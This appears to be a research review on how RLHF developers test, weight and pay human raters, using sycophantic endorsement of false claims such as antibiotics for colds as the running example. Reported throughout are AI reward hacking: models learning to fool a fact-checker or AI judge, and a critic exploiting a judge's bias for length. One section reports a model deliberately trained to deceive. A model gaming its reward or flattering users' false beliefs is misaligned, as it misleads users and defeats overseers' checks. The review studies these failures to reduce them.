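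A separate fact-checker like DeepMind's would stop the chat model from choosing its own quotations, but the model could still learn which false claims the fact-checker handles badly. Suppose raters choose between a response that endorses a false claim and one that corrects it. With good quotations, they choose the endorsement only 45% of the time for nine claims in ten, but misleading quotations lead them to choose it 70% of the time for the tenth. Raters would still favor the correction on average. But if the model initially endorsed each claim 30% of the time, training at β = 5 would reduce endorsements of the nine claims to 14% and raise endorsements of the tenth to 97%.

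Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy, because an opponent could produce the evidence the first model left out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with debate keeps a model accurate. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. In debate training, it also saw a critique, and the critic earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

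In ordinary training, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, because it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic assisted the judge, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the reward was based on the answer key. This is the most direct evidence that helping a judge can improve the model being trained. However, the judge was an AI, and the maths problems didn't include any user beliefs for the model to agree with.

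The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew steadily longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although this sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

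## Can raters be tested, trained and weighted for accuracy?

Developers can find careless or inaccurate raters by testing them, and can make group verdicts more accurate by giving accurate raters more weight. Neither step corrects a misconception that most raters share, unless the developer has correct answers from another source. Training is less well studied, and no published study appears to have taught raters to resist fluent or agreeable errors and then checked whether a chat model trained on their ratings endorsed fewer false claims.

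### Three things people call calibration

"Rater calibration" often means getting raters to apply a guideline in the same way. *TofuEval* (2024), a test of AI-written dialogue summaries, reports that agreement between raters on three qualities rose from a kappa of 0.1 to 0.3 after extra training. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, raters would go from agreeing 55% of the time to 65%. Written explanations helped because they let the researchers see whether the rater's reasoning or the guideline was at fault. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since a guideline that wrongly listed amoxicillin as a treatment for colds could also make raters agree more.

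"Rater calibration" can also mean measuring each rater's error rate against known answers. Statisticians use "calibration" for the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Someone who claims 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, even if not very accurate.

### When "90% sure" means 70%

In a hypothetical test, a rater decides 300 times which of two answers is accurate and states their confidence each time. The developer then checks the verdicts against an answer key.

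| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Weight at face value | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 100 | 62 | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The weights are log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the stated confidence in the fourth column and the measured hit rate in the last column.

The developer can correct the label by recording a "90% sure" verdict as 70%. A reward model fitted to that label with the Bradley–Terry formula would score the chosen answer 0.85 points above the rejected one, instead of 2.20.

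Correcting the weights can also change the result when several people vote. Suppose this rater picks answer A with 90% confidence, while two well-calibrated colleagues each pick B with 70% confidence. If A and B were equally likely to be the accurate answer beforehand and the raters err independently, taking each rater's confidence at face value gives A a lead of 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.50, or a 62% chance of being accurate. With this rater's weight corrected, A's chance falls to 30%.

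Measuring how well a rater's confidence matches their accuracy takes many checked answers. If a rater is right on 70% of 100 verdicts given at one confidence level, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 20 verdicts, it is about 20 points.

A rater's average accuracy can also be much higher than their accuracy on the questions that matter most. The 100 verdicts at 90% confidence might include 80 on ordinary questions, of which 64 were right, and 20 on popular misconceptions, of which only 6 were right. The overall rate is still 70%, but the rater is right about misconceptions only 30% of the time, so a label corrected to 70% would usually favour the false answer. Developers need a separate hit rate for misconceptions.

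AI raters can be calibrated to predict preference rather than correctness. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes training an AI rater to estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to another, although the preference labels in its large-scale test came from Google's Gemini. Even if such a rater were perfectly calibrated, a 70% rating would be the chance that an answer is preferred, not the chance that it is true.

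### Paying raters to pass hidden tests

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a company could tie raters' pay to golden questions, whose answers the company already knows. Every rater gets a base payment. The company estimates how committed each rater is from their answers to the golden questions, and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a test.

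With two golden questions and two options each, a rater who guesses passes both 25% of the time, while one who gets each right 95% of the time passes both about 90% of the time. If the bonus is half the base payment, being careful raises a rater's expected pay by about a third of the base payment. A rater who wouldn't make the extra effort for that amount may as well guess.

Adding golden questions makes the test more precise, but slowly, because raters adjust their effort in response. If their effort were fixed, the randomness in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. But a rater facing a precise test can ease off until they are only just likely to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when the contract is set to produce the effort the company wants, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 10 questions to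 100 cuts that quantity by a factor of about 4.5. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because raters can learn to game a small set.

The paper's theory implies two criteria for a good golden question. It should have a clear answer, because otherwise a careful rater with an unusual opinion looks like a careless one. It should also resemble the ordinary tasks, so that raters can't recognize it and make an effort only on the test.

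Ninety people recruited on Prolific took part in the experiment. Each did nine tasks, choosing the safer of two responses in each. Two of the tasks were golden questions, which have a predetermined correct answer. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the rest, they included an instruction to select a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both golden questions right.

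| Accuracy on the seven ordinary tasks | Passed both golden questions | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Raters who passed did better on the other tasks, as they should if the test is useful. The evidence that hidden questions work better than instructions is weak, because with 45 people per condition and seven ordinary tasks each, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the two gaps. Since all participants could earn the bonus, the experiment also can't show how much more careful the bonus made them.

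### When the golden answer is only a popular one

"Accuracy" in that experiment meant choosing the response that earlier raters had preferred. Liu, Cai and colleagues chose as golden questions the comparisons where a reward model's predicted preference probability, p, was close to 0 or 1. They scored certainty as 2 · |1/2 − p|, so a 50% prediction scores 0 and a 99% prediction scores 0.98. On most of the six datasets they checked, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by certainty.

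This is an easy way to find questions that people answer alike, and it probably works well for blatant cases, such as a task in which one response discouraged cyberbullying and the other gave advice on doing it anonymously. But a reward model can also score a falsehood above a correct response, as Claude 2's reward model usually did when the correct response only denied the falsehood.

Suppose raters answer a golden question by choosing between a warm recommendation of amoxicillin for a cold and a curt correction, and the majority's choice becomes the answer key. If 60 raters in 100 believe that antibiotics help and 40 know they don't, the 40 would fail. If the company dismissed everyone who failed, support for the false answer would rise from 60% to 100% of the remaining raters, and the company's records would show an improvement in rater quality.

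Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the questions the reward model picks. That would fix the problem if the experts checked the facts, not just whether the preferred answer looked better. For factual questions, developers could instead start from a reliable source, such as the CDC's page on colds, and write one answer that endorses the user's mistake and one that corrects it.

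The golden questions would need to cover true beliefs as well as false ones. If every question involved a false belief, a rater could get full marks by always choosing the answer that disagrees with the user. With equal numbers of true and false beliefs, that strategy would score 50%.

Testing raters for accuracy also takes more questions than detecting those who guess. A company needs about 110 golden questions per rater to catch 80% of raters who are right only 70% of the time, while failing no more than 5% of those who are right 80% of the time.

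### Asking the same question twice

A self-consistency check needs no answer key. The company shows a rater some comparisons a second time and counts how often the two choices match. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a formula linking those matches to effort:

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

η is the share of comparisons that the rater considers carefully, and on the rest they guess. δ allows for careful raters who change their minds, and δ/2 is how often their two choices differ. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater makes the same choice 95% of the time and a guesser 50%. A rater who matches on 85% of repeats is being careful about 78% of the time.

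Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that this often works better than having an expert check the labels. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per rater, because most of the comparisons were close calls. For example, if a careful rater and an expert each have a 60% chance of picking the first answer, they will agree 52% of the time, while the expert will agree with someone guessing at random 50% of the time.

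This argument works well for matters of taste but is weaker for facts. If careful raters pick the accurate answer 90% of the time and the expert nearly always does, agreement with the expert separates careful raters from guessers very well. But careful raters can still hold misconceptions. If only 40% of them pick the correct answer about colds, an expert who knows the answer will agree with them 40% of the time and with guessers 50% of the time.

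A self-consistency check is useful for finding raters who are guessing or undecided, but it doesn't directly measure whether their judgments are correct. A rater who firmly believes that antibiotics cure colds would pass easily, and so would one who always picks the longer answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a $5,000 rating job, 5% repetition would add $250. Twenty repeats are enough to spot a guesser, who would give the same answer both times on 17 or more of them only about once in 800 tries. But they are too few to rank ordinary raters reliably, since someone who normally gives the same answer on 85% of repeats could easily score 75% or 95%.

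### How much does removing inconsistent raters change?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how leaving out the less consistent raters affects majority verdicts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. For each rater and type of harm, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of that rater's scores by the variance expected from randomly chosen prompts, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistent. They then drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

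They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but the effect looks smaller in their detailed counts. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 labels out of 150, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed 11. The reported 18.6% roughly matches the sum of these two counts, 28 out of 150.

These are changes in judgements of harm. Li and colleagues told participants to rate by their own values, so there was no answer key, and a flipped label could be better or worse than the original. They had also selected mostly borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can easily change the majority label.

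The measure is also flawed because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Prompts about one type of harm can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who noticed the differences might get a high ratio, while one who scored them all at 90 would look consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

The result shows that choosing whom to exclude can change what a reward model learns, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the exclusions would make the model better. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company would have to test raters rather than screen them by background.

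### Giving accurate raters more votes

Instead of removing weak raters, a developer can count their votes for less. Suppose three people judge whether an answer is accurate. One is right 90% of the time and says no. The other two are each right 60% of the time and say yes. A simple majority accepts the answer. But if accurate and inaccurate answers are equally common and the raters err independently, the odds that the answer is inaccurate are

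(0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4

or an 80% chance.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates the error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. For each rater it uses a table of how often that person gives each verdict when a given label is true. The probability that an item's true label is k is then proportional to

π_k × the product, over all raters, of P(rater's verdict | true label is k)

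where π_k is how common label k is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps of the calculation. One step works out how probable each true label is, given the current error tables. The other recalculates the tables from those probabilities. The computer can start from a majority vote and alternate between the steps until the numbers settle.

The tables are useful because people often make one kind of mistake more than another. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) reports that 18 people judging whether chemical compounds were suitable to synthesise correctly identified one class 90.5% of the time and the other 71.7%. If raters of chatbot answers accepted 90.5% of accurate answers and caught 71.7% of inaccurate ones, an "inaccurate" vote would multiply the odds of an error by 0.717/0.095, or about 7.5, while an "accurate" vote would multiply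 the odds of accuracy by only 3.2.

Simulations suggest the Dawid–Skene model can help a lot. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes one with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With five votes per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels, a simpler weighting rule 88.1% and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. Without the adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene's lead narrowed to 3.0 to 3.5 points.

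### When the best rater looks like the worst

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistakes don't make another's more likely. *WISE* (2025), which uses the model to combine answers from several AI systems, states this assumption. It fails when raters share a popular misconception, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose four raters answer 100 questions and, because they share the same misconceptions, give the same wrong answers to 20 of them and get the rest right. A fifth rater, a specialist, gets those 20 right but one of the others wrong. The four outvote the specialist whenever they disagree, so measured against the majority, they seem to be right 100% of the time and the specialist 79%. The real figures are 80% and 99%. Further rounds of the calculation start from those wrong error rates and reinforce them.

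Other voting models don't solve this. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) lists two well-known ones, MACE and GLAD. In MACE, raters either give the true label or produce noise, so it is good at finding spammers. GLAD also estimates how hard each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives a version of GLAD in which the chance that a rater is right is 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A negative β could represent a question that misleads capable people. But swapping the true and false labels and reversing the sign of β leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so the votes fit both explanations equally well.

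Known answers to some questions can break the tie. In *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled videos, the researchers held the labels of a trusted subset constant and used each annotator's errors on it as a starting point for Dawid–Skene. They also gave their own experts a high initial reliability. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses the same voting formula whether error rates are measured against ground truth or estimated without it.

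Even correct error rates aren't enough if they're averaged across all topics. In the example, the four raters' true accuracy of 80% gives them a combined weight of 4 × ln(0.8/0.2), or 5.5. The specialist's 99% gives a weight of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, so the four still outvote the specialist. If the developer knew that the four always make the same mistakes, it would count their votes as a single vote with a weight of 1.4, and the specialist would outvote them. Measuring accuracy on misconceptions separately would also work, as it would for the overconfident rater.

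### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

If 80% of raters independently choose the accurate answer, any two raters agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The rate is the same if 80% choose the false answer, so a company that sees only the agreement rate can't tell whether most raters were right.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who spend long periods under strain, for instance reading distressing material, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by d, the overall preference for such answers rises by f · d. With f = 20% and d = 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%.

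A shift of that size adds ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, to the reward for the favoured kind of answer. If the favoured answers endorsed a false claim, training at β = 5 would raise the rate at which the model in the earlier example endorses it from 30% to 44%.

A large group of raters can also be less informative than it looks if they work together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, shows that they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes any estimate of the bias less precise but doesn't cause the bias, which would remain after averaging even if every rater worked alone.

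The usual test of a reward model wouldn't reveal this bias either. Developers check whether the model predicts which responses raters preferred in comparisons held out of training, but if the same strained raters labelled those comparisons, a biased model will score well.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit design but no data showing that the bias exists, and the numbers above are illustrations. They propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a shift or change after raters see more distressing prompts. Their planned pilot would measure validating language in three versions of Tülu 3, but they acknowledge that it couldn't show whether raters' state was the cause.

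For factual questions, developers can find a shared bias more directly by checking raters' verdicts against an answer key. When there is no key, comparing groups of raters can help. If nurses and the general public disagree about antibiotics, at least one group is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Can training make raters harder to fool?

Many projects train raters, but few measure what the training achieves. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), which had people judge AI feedback on fiction, required a tutorial and a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. The researchers kept checking the raters afterwards and had about 360 responses re-annotated. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 academics and graduate students practised before marking errors in AI answers. On a sample of these tasks, annotators averaged 95.7 out of 100 on F1,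 a score that falls when they miss errors or report false ones.

That score shows that well-prepared people can find errors very reliably. But these people were experts who spent about six minutes on each case, so we can't tell from the score how much of their accuracy came from practice. The DeepMind raters described earlier also improved with experience, without specific training on persuasive mistakes.

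The closest study of how rater training affects a learned reward uses a simple computer game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. They taught one group to choose the route that collected more points, and another to choose the route with better decisions, even if the points came later. A third group got no such lesson. Each group had ten people, who compared 50 pairs of routes.

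Both lessons changed people's choices in the intended direction. The researchers then trained reward models on those choices and tested how well a vehicle drove when it followed them. The lesson about good decisions led to near-optimal driving more often than no lesson did, but the lesson about points led to comparatively poor driving, even though raters had followed it well. When the researchers taught people in one game and had them rate another, only the simpler points lesson carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder lesson had tired people out.

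This is only indirect evidence about factual accuracy, because participants knew the rules of the game and no language model was involved. But it is a warning that raters can learn exactly what a course teaches and the resulting reward can still get worse.

Training raters to spot falsehoods that agree with the user could make them less accurate overall if they become suspicious of all agreement. Suppose untrained raters correctly accept 90% of answers that endorse true claims and correctly reject 60% of those that endorse false ones. After training, they reject 80% of the false endorsements but accept only 70% of the true ones. If nine in ten user claims are true, their overall accuracy falls from 87% to 71%. In a related case, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) advises that examples showing raters what an AI system can do should be representative of its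 real behaviour, because selected examples can influence the labels.

The missing experiment would randomly assign raters to a course or to ordinary instructions, have both groups rate the same answers, and train a chat model on each group's ratings. It would then compare how often the two models agree with users' false claims and how often they dispute true ones.

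## Can raters or answers be rewarded for good predictions?

Raters and answers can be rewarded for good predictions if somebody eventually finds out the right answer. A rater who earns more for accurate probabilities has no reason to exaggerate. A model trained on the accuracy of its readers' forecasts became better at conveying how sure it was. When nobody can check the answer, developers can use peer prediction, which scores reports against other reports. This can encourage honesty, but it can also reward an agreeable falsehood if most reporters sincerely believe it.

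| Design | What earns the reward | What it requires | Who took part in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a later check | A rater's probability that a careful checker will confirm an answer | A careful check of some answers | Human volunteers, in a related experiment |
| Reader forecasts | An answer, for how well its readers can then predict a fact | Known answers to the questions | A model trained with simulated readers and tested on people |
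| Peer prediction | A report, for how it compares with other reports | Several reporters | Language models only |

### Betting on what a doctor will say

Suppose a crowdworker has thirty seconds to judge answer A, which recommends amoxicillin for a cold, and a doctor will later check a random tenth of the answers properly. The worker states the probability that the doctor would confirm the answer, rather than choosing a favourite. A worker who liked answer A's warmth can still say 10%, and the developer can train the reward model on that number.

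The developer pays the worker by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier loss, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

loss = (outcome − q)²

Here q is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the doctor confirms the answer and 0 if not. A lower loss earns more money. If an answer really has a 60% chance of being confirmed, a worker who reports 60% loses 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 on average. A worker who reports 90% loses 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. In general, if the true probability is p, the expected loss is

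p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The worker can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Without the square, the loss would be the plain distance between q and the outcome. If p were 60%, reporting 60% would then give an average loss of 0.48, while reporting 100% would give only 0.40, so workers would learn to claim certainty.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) explains that the worker does best here by reporting honestly, whatever other workers do, if the company will learn the outcome. But the outcome is only the checker's verdict, so if the checker shared the misconception about antibiotics, the worker's best report for answer A would be high.

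Paying for honesty also costs less than paying for effort. A worker with no idea can say 50% and lose 0.25 points. One who does some research and reaches a well-calibrated 90% loses 0.09 points on average. If each point lost costs the worker £1, the research earns 16p, which pays for about 44 seconds of work at £13 an hour. To make ten minutes of research worthwhile, the company would have to raise the penalty to about £13.50 per point, or £135 if it checks only one answer in ten.

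### What happened when volunteers tried it

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) is the closest early attempt. They studied whether an algorithm could learn from many quick judgements and a few slow ones, because slow ones are much harder to collect. Their motivation is close to the distinction between approval and confirmation, since a video lecture can look useful after half a minute and turn out to be full of mistakes once somebody checks its sources.

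The researchers collected about 25,000 probability judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, volunteers estimated whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered after 15 seconds, could revise their answer during the next minute, and then had three more minutes. In the other task, they judged whether political statements were true and could search the web, with time limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The volunteers' goal was to minimise the Brier loss against the true answer, but the researchers did not pay them based on it. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, the researchers had struggled to find a payment scheme that stopped people from answering 50% every time or looking up answers they were supposed to estimate.

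The algorithms then had to predict each person's slow judgement. The table gives their mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow judgements in its training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, with 97% of those slow judgements hidden | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| That everyone becomes certain of the true answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |

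The algorithms kept roughly two-thirds of their improvement over always predicting 50% when they were given hardly any slow judgements. This is encouraging for a company that can make only a few careful checks, although the improvement was small to begin with, especially on political statements.

The last row is less encouraging. The prediction error there is the volunteers' own Brier loss against the truth, which was 0.242 on political statements. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. The volunteers were overconfident. The published figures imply that moving every slow judgement halfway back to 50% would have cut their loss to about 0.21, and to about 0.20 on the estimates. A few minutes with a search engine is therefore not much of a "careful check", and an algorithm that predicted these verdicts perfectly would also reproduce the volunteers' mistakes.

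Evans and colleagues say that the dataset failed. The slow judgements were too similar to the fast ones, the data couldn't show whether the better two-thirds of volunteers differed in skill, and there were too few questions for the algorithms to learn what made a question hard. The app for collecting judgements has since closed, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, the research organisation that helped run the project. The full design, in which paid raters predict the result of a careful check and a chat model trains on their predictions, still seems untested.

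### Rewarding an answer for what its readers learn

A scoring rule can also apply to the answer itself. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write paragraphs that help a reader make accurate forecasts. The reader sees a paragraph z, then faces a related question x and gives a probability to each possible answer. If the correct answer is y, the paragraph earns

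reward = log(the reader's probability for y)

This logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. Suppose the question is whether antibiotics shorten a cold, and the correct answer is that they don't. If a paragraph leaves the reader 95% sure of the correct answer, it scores ln 0.95, or about −0.05. If Answer A leaves the reader only 5% sure of it, it scores ln 0.05, or about −3.0. A warm tone affects the score only if it changes what the reader believes about the facts.

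Band and colleagues needed questions with known answers, so they took them from TriviaQA and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its subject. The first stage of training taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt at all. For each request, the model wrote many paragraphs. A stronger model merged them into one summary that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% another, the summary would give roughly those odds. Llama was then trained to imitate the summaries.

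The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward above. Asking people for a forecast after every paragraph would have been far too slow, so two smaller models simulated the reader. One listed the answers the paragraph suggested, and the other gave each a probability. The researchers subtracted a penalty whenever the probabilities didn't add up to 100%, because otherwise the simulated reader could have given every answer a high probability.

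They compared the new model with a version of Llama trained to include the right answer in its paragraph but not rewarded for expressing doubt. Readers of the new model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts, and the paragraphs were at least as accurate. This held for human readers on TriviaQA, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions that the model hadn't trained on. Readers' forecasts were about as well calibrated as those made from GPT-4's paragraphs, even though GPT-4 got far more facts right.

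The improvement also carried over to short biographies, which were not used in training. When asked about Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, the comparison model presented its whole account of his career as fact. The new model gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. Claims in its biographies were also more often correct, but Band and colleagues attribute part of this to the claims being vaguer and so easier to get right.

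This is good evidence about how a trained model behaves, and real people made some of the forecasts, but it isn't evidence about sycophancy. The requests contained no false belief for the model to endorse, and the readers were told to ignore what they already knew. A user who is convinced that antibiotics cure colds will not set that belief aside when reading a chatbot's answer.

Training with a stubborn reader could even teach the model to exaggerate. Suppose the model is 70% sure of a fact, and the reader starts at 50% and moves only halfway towards the probability the model states. To bring the reader to 70%, the model has to state 90%. It would be rewarded for doing so, and a more trusting reader would then end up overconfident. Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader, so developers would need to train with readers who react much like real users.

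Later experiments have left out the reader. The forecasting models described earlier, from Turtel, Franklin and colleagues and from Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, output their own probabilities and were rewarded based on how events turned out. This method is simpler and avoids the problem of a stubborn reader, but it suits a single forecast better than a page of advice.

### Scoring people without an answer key

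All of this needs a known answer for at least some questions. Peer prediction tries to do without one. Its best-known form is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), it asks each person two questions: what do you believe, and how will other people's answers be distributed? A person's score then has two parts:

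score = log(share who gave your answer / share that people predicted for it) − penalty for your own prediction error

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the person's own prediction. The first part of the score rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half the group endorses an answer. If the predicted share was 25%, the answer scores ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69. If the predicted share was 75%, it scores −0.41.

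This should make people honest because your own opinion is evidence about everyone else's. Suppose the share of raters who find an answer inaccurate is either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. A rater who finds it inaccurate should now think 70% is more likely, and should predict that 58% of the others will agree. Raters who find the answer accurate will predict that only 42% of the others find it inaccurate. So each rater expects their own view to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. A rater who finds the answer inaccurate expects to score about 0.07 for saying so and −0.22 for saying the opposite.

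The method therefore rewards people for reporting what they believe, and it can sometimes also identify the correct answer when most people are wrong. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes how a minority answer can win if more people give it than were expected to. Suppose 60 of 100 raters believe that antibiotics help with a cold, and 40 know that they don't. The table shows two sets of predictions they might make about each other's answers.

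| | The 60 expect to say "they help" | The 40 expect to say "they help" | Score for "they help" | Score for "they don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 know that their view is unusual | 90% | 65% | −0.28 | +0.89 |
| The 40 think that everybody knows | 50% | 20% | +0.55 | −0.41 |

In the top row, the mistaken raters assume everyone agrees with them and the others know how common the mistake is, so the truth is "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than people predicted. In the bottom row, the mistaken raters have heard the official advice and know their view is controversial, while the informed raters overestimate how far the advice has spread. The falsehood is now more common than people predicted, so the method selects it. Both rows satisfy the method's assumptions, and all the raters are honest. Health campaigns could plausibly produce either pattern.

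### A truth serum for a language model

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score without human raters to make models less sycophantic. The researchers wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of a user's opinion. They had the model answer each training question 64 times, each time with a prediction of how many people would say "true". The 64 answers served as the crowd, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely.

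This scoring is useful here because all 64 answers come from a model that has seen the user's opinion and may repeat it. If the model repeats the opinion in every answer and predicts that it will, the result matches the prediction and every answer scores zero, whereas a reward for agreement alone would give every answer the maximum score.

Before training, adding the user's opinion changed the answer of the main model, SmolLM3, on 23% of the test questions. After training, it changed only 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion included and fell by two points without it. A reward based on the correct answers worked about as well, reducing the share of changed answers to 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced it to 1% with roughly an eightieth of the computing, so the truth serum makes sense only where correct answers are scarce.

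The method worked less well on other models of similar size:

| Model | Change in how often the user's opinion changed the answer |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 points |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 points |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 points |

Only the SmolLM3 change was statistically significant. For Phi-3, the automatic procedure picked a version that had stopped discriminating between questions, and so gave the same answer with and without the opinion. The researchers chose an earlier version by hand, using the correct answers. In a separate test with repeated pushback, all five models held their position for longer, three of them significantly. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and the true-or-false test had 100 questions.

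It's also unclear why the method worked. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the predictions, which gives the same reward for a sycophantic answer as for an honest one, the effect of the user's opinion still fell by about 14 points. They say their theory can't explain this. A variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups didn't help, while one with a weaker guarantee did. They conjecture that the important factor is a bonus for rarer answers. The experiment shows that this kind of training can reduce sycophancy in at least one small model, but it is much weaker evidence that the economic theory explains why.

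### When one answer helps to predict another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a form of peer prediction that can score whole explanations. Several participant models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without seeing anyone else's and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is the source, and the one whose answer it is predicting is the target. The source earns

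score = log P(target's answer given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the source scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.3, the source scores −0.51. Every participant takes each role in turn. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how they tend to answer.

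The hope is that good answers help the most with prediction. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip up, whereas a wrong answer gives little help in predicting a right one. The expert doesn't have to know who is correct, because its prediction is scored against the target's real answer.

In the main experiment, four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and one of them had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers used answer keys only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each pair as the preferred one.

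This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with such a weak expert, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. But the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive. The method repaired damage that the researchers had done on purpose, but this doesn't show that it can make a normal chat model more truthful.

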